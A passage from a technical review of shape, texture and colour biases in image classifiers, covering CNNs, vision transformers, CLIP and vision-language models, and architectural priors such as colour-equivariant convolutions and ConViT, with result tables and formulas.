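| 50% | 50.8 / 18.3 | 15.4 / 55.8 |
| 75% | 44.9 / 29.3 | 8.8 / 74.7 |
| 100% | 11.4 / 85.5 | 0.0 / 100.0 |

When the texture matched the label in 75% of training images and the object matched it in all of them, the CNNs trained from scratch still classified images by texture more than eight times as often as by object. Availability therefore outweighed predictivity in photographs too, although these CNNs were poor at recognising objects even when the texture was uninformative. The classifiers on fixed inputs still classified by object more often, probably partly because most of their inputs came from networks whose earlier training had made objects easier to detect.

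How available a cue is therefore depends on what a network has already learned, as well as on its design and the images. An experiment that starts from random weights, like Kayyam's, shows which cue is easiest to learn at the beginning of training. A different cue may be easiest for a network that has already learned from a million photographs and is then trained on new images. The advantage from earlier training has limits, since even the classifiers on fixed inputs mostly followed the texture once it predicted the label perfectly.

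## 2021–2026: transformers, larger datasets and language supervision

Most people who use a vision model download one that a company or university has already trained on millions of images, along with its bias towards some cues over others. From 2021 the available models included ViTs, and several teams tested them on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. They had some reason to expect ViTs to differ from CNNs, because attention links distant parts of an image from the first block, which might make outlines easier to learn.

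### The first comparisons

Tuli and colleagues compared four ViTs with a ResNet-50. All five had trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million photographs, and then on ordinary ImageNet. The ViTs chose the shape more often, but even the smallest ViT had more than three times as many weights as the ResNet.

The team then trained the smallest ViT and the ResNet further, using the six augmentations that Hermann and colleagues had tested, such as noise and colour distortion. Both networks became more biased towards shape but lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs, the ResNet more than the ViT.

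Tuli and colleagues also wanted to know whether the networks made the same mistakes as people. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ will sometimes both be right or both be wrong by chance, at a rate of c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If c_obs is the rate at which this actually happens, their error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

By this measure, the ViTs were closer to people than the ResNet was. But κ doesn't measure which wrong answer an observer gives. The ResNet was closer on the full pattern of confusions, such as how often cars were labelled as trucks. The augmentations raised the ResNet's shape score but made its errors less like people's, so a network that classifies by shape more often doesn't necessarily classify more like a person.

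In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared networks of nearly equal size. Their main ViT, the small version of DeiT (a family of ViTs designed to train on ordinary ImageNet alone), preferred shape more than a ResNet-50 did. However, ViTs usually train with heavy augmentation, which Hermann and colleagues had found can itself raise the shape score considerably. Naseer and colleagues matched the training photographs, as Tuli and colleagues had, and also matched network size, which Tuli and colleagues had not, but they did not match the augmentation.

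### A separate token for shape

Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT on Stylized-ImageNet, this time without augmentation. The small version followed shape in 93% of its cue-conflict decisions and the tiny version in 87%, compared with 81% for the stylised ResNet-50 of Geirhos and colleagues. But their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.5% and 40.5% respectively. The ResNet reached 60.2%, partly because its training started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs.

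To avoid this loss, the team gave DeiT a second output by adding a shape token alongside the usual class token. The shape token learned to reproduce the predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images.

| Small DeiT | Shape score (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on stylised images only | 93 | 52.5 |
| With shape token: answer from class token | 39 | 75.3 |
| With shape token: answer from shape token | 47 | 67.7 |

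The two tokens use the same patches and weights but have different preferences. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and only 0.35 in the tiny version. In an earlier DeiT, whose second token was not specially trained on shape, the similarity was about 0.95. The effect is modest, though, since even the shape token scored below 50%.

Naseer and colleagues consider it hard to get both shape-based and texture-based answers from a single CNN. That may be too strong, because retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 can change its preference between shape and texture. A CNN with two last layers could therefore give one answer with each preference.

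### A tiny transformer and a large one

*Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest of the early comparisons, covering 20 ready-made models, including Swin and MLP-Mixer. Swin is a ViT that restricts attention to small windows of patches and shifts the windows from layer to layer. MLP-Mixer mixes information across patches with fully connected layers and uses no convolution or attention. The table shows a selection of the models.

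| Model | Design | Weights (millions) | Shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | 138 | 16.1 |
| Swin, tiny | ViT with local windows | 28 | 25.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 26 | 26.2 |
| DeiT, tiny | ViT | 5 | 29.4 |
| AlexNet | CNN | 61 | 29.8 |
| MLP-Mixer, base | fully connected | 60 | 36.9 |
| DeiT, small | ViT | 22 | 38.3 |
| Swin, large | ViT with local windows | 197 | 40.2 |
| DeiT, base | ViT | 86 | 42.3 |
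| ViT, base | ViT | 86 | 49.1 |
| ViT, large | ViT | 304 | 55.4 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that ViTs and MLP-Mixers favour shape more than CNNs do, and point out that the tiny DeiT, with a fifth of ResNet-50's weights, scores 3.2 points higher on shape bias. But published scores for a standard ResNet-50 differ by twice that much, and AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, scores slightly higher than the tiny DeiT.

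The large ViT's much higher figure of 55.4% may not be due to its design alone, because it also has nearly twelve times as many weights as ResNet-50. It probably trained on more images too, since the public versions of the large ViT, such as those that Tuli and colleagues used, had trained on ImageNet-21K, while the DeiT models and ResNet-50 normally train on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

Comparisons in the table give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. The three DeiT models share a design and a training set, and the score rises by 13 points from tiny to base, so size has a large effect. The base versions of DeiT and ViT have the same design and size but different training, and their scores differ by 7 points. The small DeiT is the closest match to ResNet-50 in size and scores 12 points higher, but its heavier augmentation could account for some or all of the gap.

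Local connections may also matter. The tiny Swin, whose attention is local in the way a CNN's filters are, is about the size of the small DeiT but scores 13 points lower, about the same as ResNet-50. MLP-Mixer has no attention, but it connects all patches from the start and scores higher than all four CNNs. Both results fit Tuli and colleagues' suggestion that local connections encourage a network to classify by texture. However, these are ready-made models, so differences in training could produce the same pattern.

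### A modern CNN against a ViT

By 2021 ResNet-50 was six years old, and ViTs had the benefit of newer training methods. ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, is a fairer comparison for ViTs than ResNet-50 because it borrows several of their design details and matches their accuracy. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared ConvNeXt and ViT under supervised and CLIP training.

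The supervised models all trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet. At the Base size, ConvNeXt and ViT each have just under 90 million weights and classify 85.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The other models trained with CLIP, a contrastive method that uses captions from the web. CLIP trains one network for images and another for text to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors, much as SimCLR does for two views of the same photograph. A new image is classified by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", whose vector is nearest to the image's. The Base CLIP models trained on the same 400 million captioned images and reached 66.3% (ConvNeXt) and 67.0% (ViT) on ImageNet without training on its labels.

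| Shape score (%) | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ConvNeXt | 28.1 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Supervised ViT | – | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | – | – | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| CLIP ViT | – | – | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |

With supervised training, the ViT leads the ConvNeXt at every named size, but models with the same name can differ in size. The Huge ViT has 632 million weights, while the Huge ConvNeXt has 350 million. The Base models are well matched, and the ViT leads by 6.5 points. The Small ViT leads the Tiny ConvNeXt, its closest match in size, by 6.9 points. These two gaps are the best available estimate of what the architecture contributes under ordinary supervised training. They may be too high or too low because the two designs had different training recipes.

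CLIP training reduces the difference between the Base models to half a point. At larger sizes, ConvNeXt has the stronger shape bias, by 3.0 points at Large and 8.5 at Huge, with fewer weights. Like Tuli and colleagues, Vishniakov and colleagues suspect that the local nature of convolution favours texture. If so, the effect is weak enough for a different training method to reverse the order.

The table also partly separates the effect of model size from that of data. All the supervised models were trained on the same photographs, so ConvNeXt's increase from 28.1% to 41.3% cannot come from more data. The Large and Huge CLIP models, however, were trained on two billion captioned images instead of 400 million, so their higher scores could come from the additional images as well as from their size.

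Vishniakov and colleagues found signs that models also rely on texture in unaltered photographs. Annotators had marked what was unusual about each image, such as the object's pose, lighting or texture. For each factor, the team divided a model's error rate on the marked images by its overall error rate. All four Base models had their highest ratio for unusual texture, although this ratio was lower for the CLIP models. This is consistent with relying on texture, but objects with unusual textures may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

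### Six hundred models and one very large one

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) tested 624 CNNs, ViTs and related models. Their scores ranged from about 10% to 60%. More accurate models tended to choose shape more often, with a correlation of 0.45, so accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how often models chose shape. The correlation was 0.78 among ResNeXt models, a family of CNNs, but 0.22 and not statistically significant among ViTs.

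EfficientNet-L2, a CNN, had the highest shape score, just over 60%, although nobody had trained it to prefer shape. It was also the most accurate of the 624 models. Its training method, Noisy Student, uses an earlier network to label a large collection of unlabelled photographs, then trains a new network on them with strong augmentation. The extra photographs, the augmentation and the network's size could all have contributed to the high shape score.

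Oliveira and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy increases the preference for shape, so special methods to increase it may be unnecessary. Their correlation only weakly supports this, because the more accurate models are often larger and trained on more data. Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks that differed only in training and found that the more accurate ones had a weaker preference for shape.

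The team also used the method of Islam and colleagues to estimate what share of a layer's units encodes each cue. In the second-to-last layer, models with more shape units had fewer texture units, with a correlation of −0.91. The team interprets this as competition between the two cues, but some of the correlation is arithmetic. The shares for shape, texture and everything else must add up to 100%, and the share for everything else barely changed, so a model with more shape units almost had to have fewer texture units.

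The highest published score for an ordinary classifier comes from a ViT with 22 billion weights, which Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. The largest earlier ViT of its kind had four billion. Vishniakov and colleagues report that the 22-billion-weight model scored 87%, close to the 96% of human adults. This is strong evidence that a network can come to prefer shape without stylised images. But the model also trained on a private Google collection of several billion photographs, so its score does not show what size alone can do. The score also cannot settle the comparison between architectures, because no one has trained a CNN of that size on the same images.

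### How language might favour shape

The CLIP models in Vishniakov's comparison scored higher than the supervised ones, by 12.6 points for the Base ConvNeXt and 6.6 for the Base ViT. One possible reason is that web collections contain many drawings, logos and toys. A cartoon lemon has no pitted peel, but its caption still contains the word "lemon", so texture becomes a less reliable cue, much as it does in Stylized-ImageNet. Consistent with this, the CLIP models did better than the supervised ones on sketches and artistic renditions but worse on most other altered versions of ImageNet. The number of images probably matters less, since Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50 with 100 million additional images scored no higher than their baseline.

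Captions themselves could also affect shape bias. Many mention a dog without naming its breed, whereas ImageNet's labels distinguish breeds. Everyday nouns also tend to name things of similar shape, which is how Smith and colleagues explained the shape bias in children. An effect of captions is therefore plausible, but comparing CLIP with supervised training cannot isolate it, because the images differ as well as the text. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which CLIP training raised the shape-bias scores of ViTs but not of CNNs.

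Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, came closer to isolating language by keeping the images and labels the same. Their first method uses a short description of each category. A frozen language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and training then encourages the vision network to treat two images as similar when the descriptions of their categories are similar. For a batch of N images, let S_v hold the similarities between every pair of image vectors and S_l those between the matching description vectors. The training objective is

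$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the usual classification penalty and λ sets the weight of the second. An ordinary label treats a cat as no more like a dog than like a keyboard. The added term penalises a network that places a cat near a keyboard because of some shared surface pattern.

The second method inserts a frozen block from a language model between the vision network and its final classifier, without using any descriptions. The image features therefore pass through a transformation learned from text.

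Both methods shifted the networks markedly from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. The first also increased accuracy on TinyImageNet from 58.7% to 65.6%. Language can therefore increase a network's reliance on shape without additional images, at least in small networks. The evidence for the second method is weaker, because the inserted block also makes the network deeper and the team trained it with a different optimiser.

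Neither method helped much against a colour shortcut. In one test, each category of training images had its own colour tint. An unguided network reached 16.5% accuracy on the test images, and the two guided networks reached 18.2% and 18.5%. Guessing among the ten categories would give 10%.

### Classifying by generating

Image generators offer a very different way to use language. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image, given a text description of what the image shows. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, by Priyank Jaini and colleagues, turns such a model into a classifier. The program adds noise to the test image and has the model restore it once for each possible description, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of an elephant". It then chooses the description that gave the best restoration:

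$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \hat{x}(x_t, y)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here x is the image, xₜ is the same image at noise level t, x̂ is the restored version, and w is a weight for each noise level. When used in this way, Google's image generator Imagen chose shape in 99% of its cue-conflict decisions, slightly more often than people do. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that generative classifiers were the only known models to reach human levels.

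Most of the difference between Imagen and a standard classifier may come from the noise, because noise hides fine texture and an ordinary ResNet-50 had reached 78% when trained and tested on noisy images. The objective could also contribute, since a generator has to produce the whole animal, while a classifier needs only the features that distinguish the categories. Imagen is also much larger than a ResNet-50 and learned from a vast collection of captioned images.

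### Asking a model to look at the shape

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, usually a CLIP network, with a large language model. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. Gavrikov and colleagues showed a range of these models the cue-conflict images and asked which of 16 categories best described each one. The models that followed the instructions had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%, so all of them chose shape more often than texture. When the models wrote free-form descriptions instead, the average shape bias hardly changed.

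The preference seems to come mostly from the encoder. CLIP's large ViT, which many of the models use, scores about 60% without a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise that most vision-language models score higher than this, but they also compared each of 11 models with its own encoder. Five scored higher and six lower, and the average difference was almost zero. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction.

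The language model does change how strongly one cue dominates. In the three models whose probabilities the team could inspect, nearly all of the probability went to a single answer. In one of them, the second most likely answer was usually an unrelated category rather than the one matching the other cue, although the encoder's output contained information about both cues.

The team also tried to change the preference with instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." Asking for texture usually had more effect than asking for shape, because the models already tended to use shape. Another language model then searched for better prompts, which moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's score between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the final test, so new images might give a smaller range. Instructions also change people's preference only partly.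 Participants' score fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts. The one closest to shape against texture combines the coarse structure of one image, which would survive heavy blurring, with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time, but no model chose it more than 61.0% of the time. This conflict only loosely matches shape against texture, because sharp outlines are also fine detail, but the result suggests that these models still differ from people in how they use large forms.

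Model size had little effect on this preference, but it mattered far more for images with the name of one object printed over a picture of another. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion weights, chose the pictured object 29.4% of the time, while the model with 27 billion weights chose it 96.5% of the time.

Prompts could not reliably make the models use coarse structure or fine detail. In the four models tested, optimised prompts raised the share of coarse-structure choices to at most 67.5% and of fine-detail choices to at most 66.7%. The team then left all the weights of two models unchanged and trained 32 extra vectors, called steering tokens, which join the image patches inside the encoder. With one set of tokens, InternVL3.5 chose the coarse image 98.8% of the time, and with another set it chose the detailed image 98.7% of the time. The tokens had not been trained on the object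 categories in this test. Like the shape token of Naseer and colleagues, these results show that a single set of weights can support opposite preferences, so a model's usual preference is a poor guide to which cues it can use.

### Colour again

Networks trained from scratch on small drawings learn colour more easily than shape, while large models trained on varied data tend to prefer shape. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* describes a modern version of the dax experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini. The team photographed new toy objects so the pictures could not have been in the training data. In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. In the others, it extended a single new name to further objects or picked the odd one out.

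Overall, the models relied more on shape than on colour. This preference was usually stronger with photographs than with written descriptions such as "a green cube", although two models showed the opposite pattern in the odd-one-out task. With descriptions, the models also gave more weight to whichever property came first. They still showed a weak preference for shape on average, which cannot come from visual processing because there was no image. Some of what looks like a visual preference in these models may therefore be knowledge about how people use names.

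The results of *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) seem to point the other way. The paper tests memory for places by showing a model a computer-generated landscape with four landmarks and asking it to find the same landscape among four candidates, usually from a different angle. The landmarks differ only in shape in one version, only in colour in another, and in both in a third. Two further versions show bare mountain peaks. When the viewpoint changed, 16 vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were right 12.9% of the time with shape alone and 25.5% of the time in the other four versions combined.

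The test does not show whether the models preferred colour to shape, because the two never pointed to different answers. The models also did no better than chance (25%) with colour alone (25.0%) or with shape and colour together (22%). They scored below chance with shape alone, which suggests that something in those images misled them, but that result rests on only 16 different trials, each given to all 16 models. The models tended to fail on the same trials, so their 256 answers are much weaker evidence than 256 independent ones would be. Frey suggests that colour may simply have made the landmarks in these images easier to tell apart.

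The 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues also tested a different kind of colour conflict. They put the brightness patterns of three photographs into the red, green and blue channels of one image. Models and people both chose the green photograph most often, and prompts barely changed this. The test measures sensitivity to the three channels rather than knowledge that lemons are yellow. The team suggests an explanation based on architecture. A ViT's first step mixes the three colour values of every pixel in a patch with the patch's spatial pattern, which may make them hard to separate in later layers. Testing this hypothesis would require training encoders that keep colour separate for longer.

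## 2021–2026: building a prior in instead of widening the data

Training on large, varied image collections can make a network rely more on shape, but such collections are not always available. A set of car photographs may contain thousands of red cars and hardly any blue ones, and a network trained on it may fail on a blue car. An engineer who knows that cars come in any colour could look for more photographs or recolour the existing ones. The engineer could instead build this knowledge into the network, so that it does not need examples of every colour.

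### What a prior saves and what it costs

Suppose a network has to name ten shapes, each of which can appear in any of 12 evenly spaced hues. A network that learned nothing about a green star from a red one would need examples of all 120 combinations. A network built so that its answer cannot change with hue would need only ten examples, one of each shape in any hue. With n hues, this prior therefore reduces the number of examples needed by at most a factor of n. The real saving is smaller, because ordinary networks also generalise somewhat from one hue to another.

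A network whose answer cannot change with hue is *invariant* to hue. If x is an image, T is a change of hue and Φ is the network, then

$$\Phi(Tx) = \Phi(x)$$

*Equivariance* is a weaker requirement. The output may change, but only in a fixed way, T′, that corresponds to the change in the input:

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

A CNN's filters already have this property for shifts in position, so a CNN may need fewer views of an object than a ViT does.

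The difference between hue invariance and hue equivariance matters when the label depends on colour. A hue-invariant network has to give a green tomato and a red one the same label, so if half of the tomatoes are ripe and only their hue shows it, the network can't judge ripeness better than chance. A hue-equivariant network can use the same filters to recognise both as tomatoes and still retain their colour.

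### Sharing shapes across colours

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, built equivariance to hue into a CNN. An ordinary CNN reuses each filter at every position, and theirs also reuses it in several hues.

Hue is an angle on the colour circle. If a pixel's red, green and blue values are coordinates, all greys lie on one diagonal line, and changing the hue rotates the pixel around that line. A turn of 120° moves each value to the next channel, so red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red.

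In the first layer, the network learns a filter ψ and makes copies of it with rotated colours. With three hues, a filter that responds to a yellow lemon tip gets one copy for cyan tips and one for magenta tips. The response of copy k at position x is

$$R(x,k) = \sum_{y} f(y)\cdot H^{k}\,\psi(y-x)$$

where f(y) is the colour of the pixel at y and H rotates the hue by one step. If the hue of the whole image shifts by m steps, the new response of copy k is the old response of copy k − m. The same numbers appear, but in the maps of different copies.

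Later layers combine the maps from all the copies with weights that rotate in the same order, so the property carries through the network. Taking the maximum over the copies at any point makes the result invariant, because the maximum is the same whichever copy produced it.

Lengyel and colleagues tested the design on handwritten digits in red, green and blue, which the network had to classify by both digit and colour. The 1,514 training images were very unevenly divided among the 30 categories, so a digit could be common in one colour and rare in another. The equivariant network reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary CNN with about as many weights, and its advantage was largest on the rare categories.

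Taking the maximum over the copies at the end cut its accuracy to 29.4%. An invariant network cannot tell the three colours apart, so even if it recognised every digit, it would get only a third of the answers right.

In another test, the network had to name only the digit, and each digit had its own typical hue. The equivariant network beat the ordinary one however much the hues varied. But once the standard deviation of the hues reached 48°, the invariant network beat both, because colour was then mostly noise. The best prior therefore depends on how informative the cue is in the data.

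For photographs, the team used ResNet-18 and a version with colour-equivariant layers in the first two of its four stages. They tested both on images with original and shifted hues, averaging the shifted results over the full colour circle. They also trained both with random colour changes (colour jitter).

| Network | Flowers: ordinary / hue-shifted (%) | ImageNet: ordinary / hue-shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
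| ResNet-18 | 66.8 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 54.7 |
| With colour-equivariant layers | 68.4 / 33.3 | 70.0 / 62.3 |
| ResNet-18 trained with colour jitter | 68.8 / 68.4 | 69.4 / 67.1 |
| Colour-equivariant layers and colour jitter | 71.7 / 71.4 | 69.4 / 68.7 |

The built-in prior made the network more robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Colour jitter improved robustness far more, especially on the flowers, and combining the two worked best. The prior covered only three hue shifts (0° and 120° in either direction), and accuracy on the flowers peaked at those three, while jitter exposed the network to many hues in between.

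An augmentation can replace the prior only if it covers the variation in the images the network will later classify. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each photograph, raised the ordinary network's accuracy on flowers to 75.5%, but accuracy on hue-shifted flowers was still only 16.0%.

Equivariance also requires more computation. Each extra hue adds another set of maps, so Lengyel and colleagues made their networks narrower to keep the number of weights the same. With equivariant layers in all four stages, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 66.9%. Adding more hues also causes a problem because rotated colours can fall outside the range of valid red, green and blue values. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) shows that the original first layer is exactly equivariant only with three hues, or trivially with one. The paper's version of that layer reduces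 the equivariance error by a factor of more than 1,000.

Shifting a photograph's hue preserves both its outlines and its surface patterns. These results therefore show that the models depend less on particular colours, but not whether they rely on shape or texture instead.

### A transformer that starts out as a convolution

*ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) showed that a built-in prior need not be permanent. Its ViT starts training with the locality of a CNN but can lose it later.

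Each attention layer in a ViT has several heads, which carry out the attention step in parallel with different weights. In ConViT, the share of information that patch i takes from patch j is a mixture:

$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\,C_{ij} + g\,P_{ij}$$

C comes from comparing the contents of the two patches, as in an ordinary ViT. P depends only on where patch j lies relative to patch i. The gate g is a learned number between 0 and 1, separate for each head. (The network rescales the mixture so that each patch's shares add up to one.)

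Before training, each head's P concentrates on a patch in one direction. Nine heads together cover a 3 by 3 block of patches, much like a convolutional filter. The gate starts at about 0.73, so position matters more than content at first. Training can then lower the gate or spread P over a wider area. Ten of the twelve blocks work this way.

The team compared ConViT with DeiT, an ordinary ViT, on different fractions of ImageNet. They trained for more passes on the smaller subsets, so every network processed the same total number of images.

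| Share of ImageNet | DeiT accuracy (%) | ConViT accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8 | 47.8 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0 | 59.6 | 11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1 | 73.7 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6 | 78.2 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9 | 81.4 | 1.5 |

ConViT trained on 5% of the photographs was about as accurate as DeiT trained on 10%, so the change of design had roughly the same effect on accuracy as doubling the data. ConViT's advantage shrank steadily as the data grew.

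Only part of this advantage comes from the convolutional start. The ConViT in the table has 27 million weights and DeiT has 22 million, so the team also compared versions of equal size. With 10% of ImageNet, ConViT led by 11.9 points. Position-based attention alone accounted for 6.8 of these points, and the convolutional start and trainable gate together accounted for the other 5.1. With all of ImageNet, ConViT led by 3.1 points, of which the start and gate contributed only 0.6.

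After training, the gates in layers 6 to 10 had fallen to about zero, so those layers practically ignored position. Some heads in the first five layers still relied on it. DeiT moved part of the way towards the same arrangement without any prior. All its layers became more local during the first few passes through the data, but its upper layers later spread their attention again.

These gains are in accuracy. ConViT's prior influences where a patch gets its information but doesn't specify whether that information is shape, colour or texture. If Tuli and colleagues are right that local connections encourage reliance on texture, starting with a convolutional prior could even make a model rely less on shape.

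### Designing a network to use shape

A prior for shape is harder to write down than one for hue. Changing an image's hue is a simple rotation in colour space, but no comparable formula turns lemon peel into fur, brick and every other surface while leaving the outline alone. Designs that aim at shape therefore cannot guarantee invariance to texture, but they try to make local surface patterns harder to use.

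Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, built in a bias towards shape by keeping only the strongest responses in each feature map, for example the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero. The idea comes from the visual cortex of macaques, where only four to six of about 1,000 neurons respond strongly to any one natural image. The team suspected that strong responses mark the parts of an object, while texture produces many weaker ones. To test this, they synthesised images that matched a network's responses to a photograph. When they left out the strongest responses, the texture survived but much of the structure disappeared.

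This changes the architecture, and it can work even without retraining. Adding it to already trained versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 raised their scores on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues to about the level of leading ViTs, although the effect varied greatly between categories. But the scores could have risen just because the models gave fewer texture answers.

The training results are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs from ten ImageNet categories and tested it on stylised ones. With the sparse layer, accuracy on the stylised images rose from 49.3% to 55.4%, and in a second set of ten categories from 52.4% to 59.7%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose by about two points in each set. The training images were the same with and without the layer, so the layer must have caused the gains. But the team had picked categories with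 distinctive shapes, and choosing among ten categories is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) made an even smaller change. They made each max-pooling window skip every other position, so that a 3 by 3 window spans 5 by 5 positions. This adds no weights. They kept all the filters of a pretrained CNN fixed and trained only its last layer on each of six small datasets.

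| Dataset | Standard pooling (%) | Spaced pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 |

Sawada and colleagues read this as a shift towards shape. The large loss on dog breeds fits this interpretation, because telling breeds apart requires texture. But a network with a stronger preference for shape should also improve on sketches, and this one got slightly worse. The spaced pooling may instead have disrupted filters that had learned to work with the original spacing, which would hurt most where fine detail matters. A cue-conflict test could help separate these explanations.

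The team also proposed a way to predict which datasets would benefit from spaced pooling. A program smooths each image, removing fine texture but keeping strong edges, then measures how similar the result is to the original. They recommend it for datasets that score above 0.8. Four of the six datasets scored above 0.8, and accuracy rose in two of those and fell in the other two.

### Shape through a teacher

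In *The Shape of Events* (2026), Kihara, Yasuki and Taki kept the network's design and changed its training data. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so when the camera or the scene moves, edges produce a strong signal and uniform areas produce none.

The team took a ResNet-34 that had been trained on event recordings and used it as a teacher for another ResNet-34, which received ordinary photographs. In this method, called distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each category, as well as the correct label:

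$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here α was 0.2, and τ, which softens the probabilities, was 3. The label therefore had a weight of 0.8 and the teacher a weight of 1.8.

The student scored 37.5% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 21.2% for a network trained without the teacher. It also depended less on colour. Converting photographs to greyscale lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 11.5 for the other network. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

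The architecture was the same in both cases, so the preference came from data, through the teacher. The event recordings show ImageNet photographs on a monitor, so they added no new objects, only another view of the same photographs with most of the colour and plain surface removed. Choosing a camera that discards colour and plain surface is a prior in much the same sense as choosing an augmentation.

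Some of the effect does not require a special camera. Kihara and colleagues trained another teacher on edge maps that a standard program had extracted from the photographs. Its student did about as well as the event student on sketches and hue-shifted photographs, but its cue-conflict score rose only to 27.0%. Doing well on sketches evidently does not ensure that a model classifies by shape when texture conflicts with it. The event teacher also helped less under a stronger training recipe and with larger CNNs.

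### Evidence that data can replace a prior

ConViT's shrinking lead fits the claim Dosovitskiy and colleagues made when they introduced the ViT that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their largest comparison supports this for accuracy. After training on about 300 million images, their Large ViT reached 87.8% on ImageNet, while a very large ResNet trained on the same images reached 87.5% and needed almost 15 times as much processor time. When trained on ImageNet alone, the Large ViT was less accurate than the smaller Base version, so it could not use its extra capacity without more data.

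Accuracy does not show whether one network has learned the regularities built into another. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) tested this directly with ResNet-18 and a ViT, each with and without training. They altered an image, for example by shifting it or changing its brightness, and compared how far the network's internal vector moved with the distance between the vectors of two different images.

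The trained ViT was slightly more invariant to shifts than the trained ResNet, despite having no convolution. The untrained ResNet was equivariant to shifts but not very invariant, as expected from its design. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes of appearance, even without augmentation, and the two architectures ended up similar. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the data is the main source of invariance. Their experiment separates training from architecture, but because they used only ImageNet, it does not show which properties of a dataset matter.

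Training data can still improve how a network handles a property that its architecture is meant to supply. Convolution is supposed to handle shifts, yet ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 69.1% when the team randomly shifted the training images by up to 30%. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) offers an explanation. Networks lose equivariance mainly through aliasing, in which detail too fine for a feature map's grid turns into a false coarser pattern. This happens even in networks designed to be equivariant. The same study found that model size, data size and training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than architecture does. But in every type of model, learned equivariance was weaker on new images than on the training images.

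Bouchacourt and colleagues also looked for the alterations that best account for differences between photographs of the same category. For each category, they tried many alterations and picked the one that made pairs of photographs most similar. In 78% of cases, it changed appearance, such as colour or brightness, rather than geometry. The best alteration varied by category, and for fabrics such as velvet and wool it was often rotation, alone or with a change of appearance. No single alteration helped across all categories, which is a problem for any prior that treats them alike, because colour may be irrelevant for cars but important for fruit.

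### Variety rather than quantity

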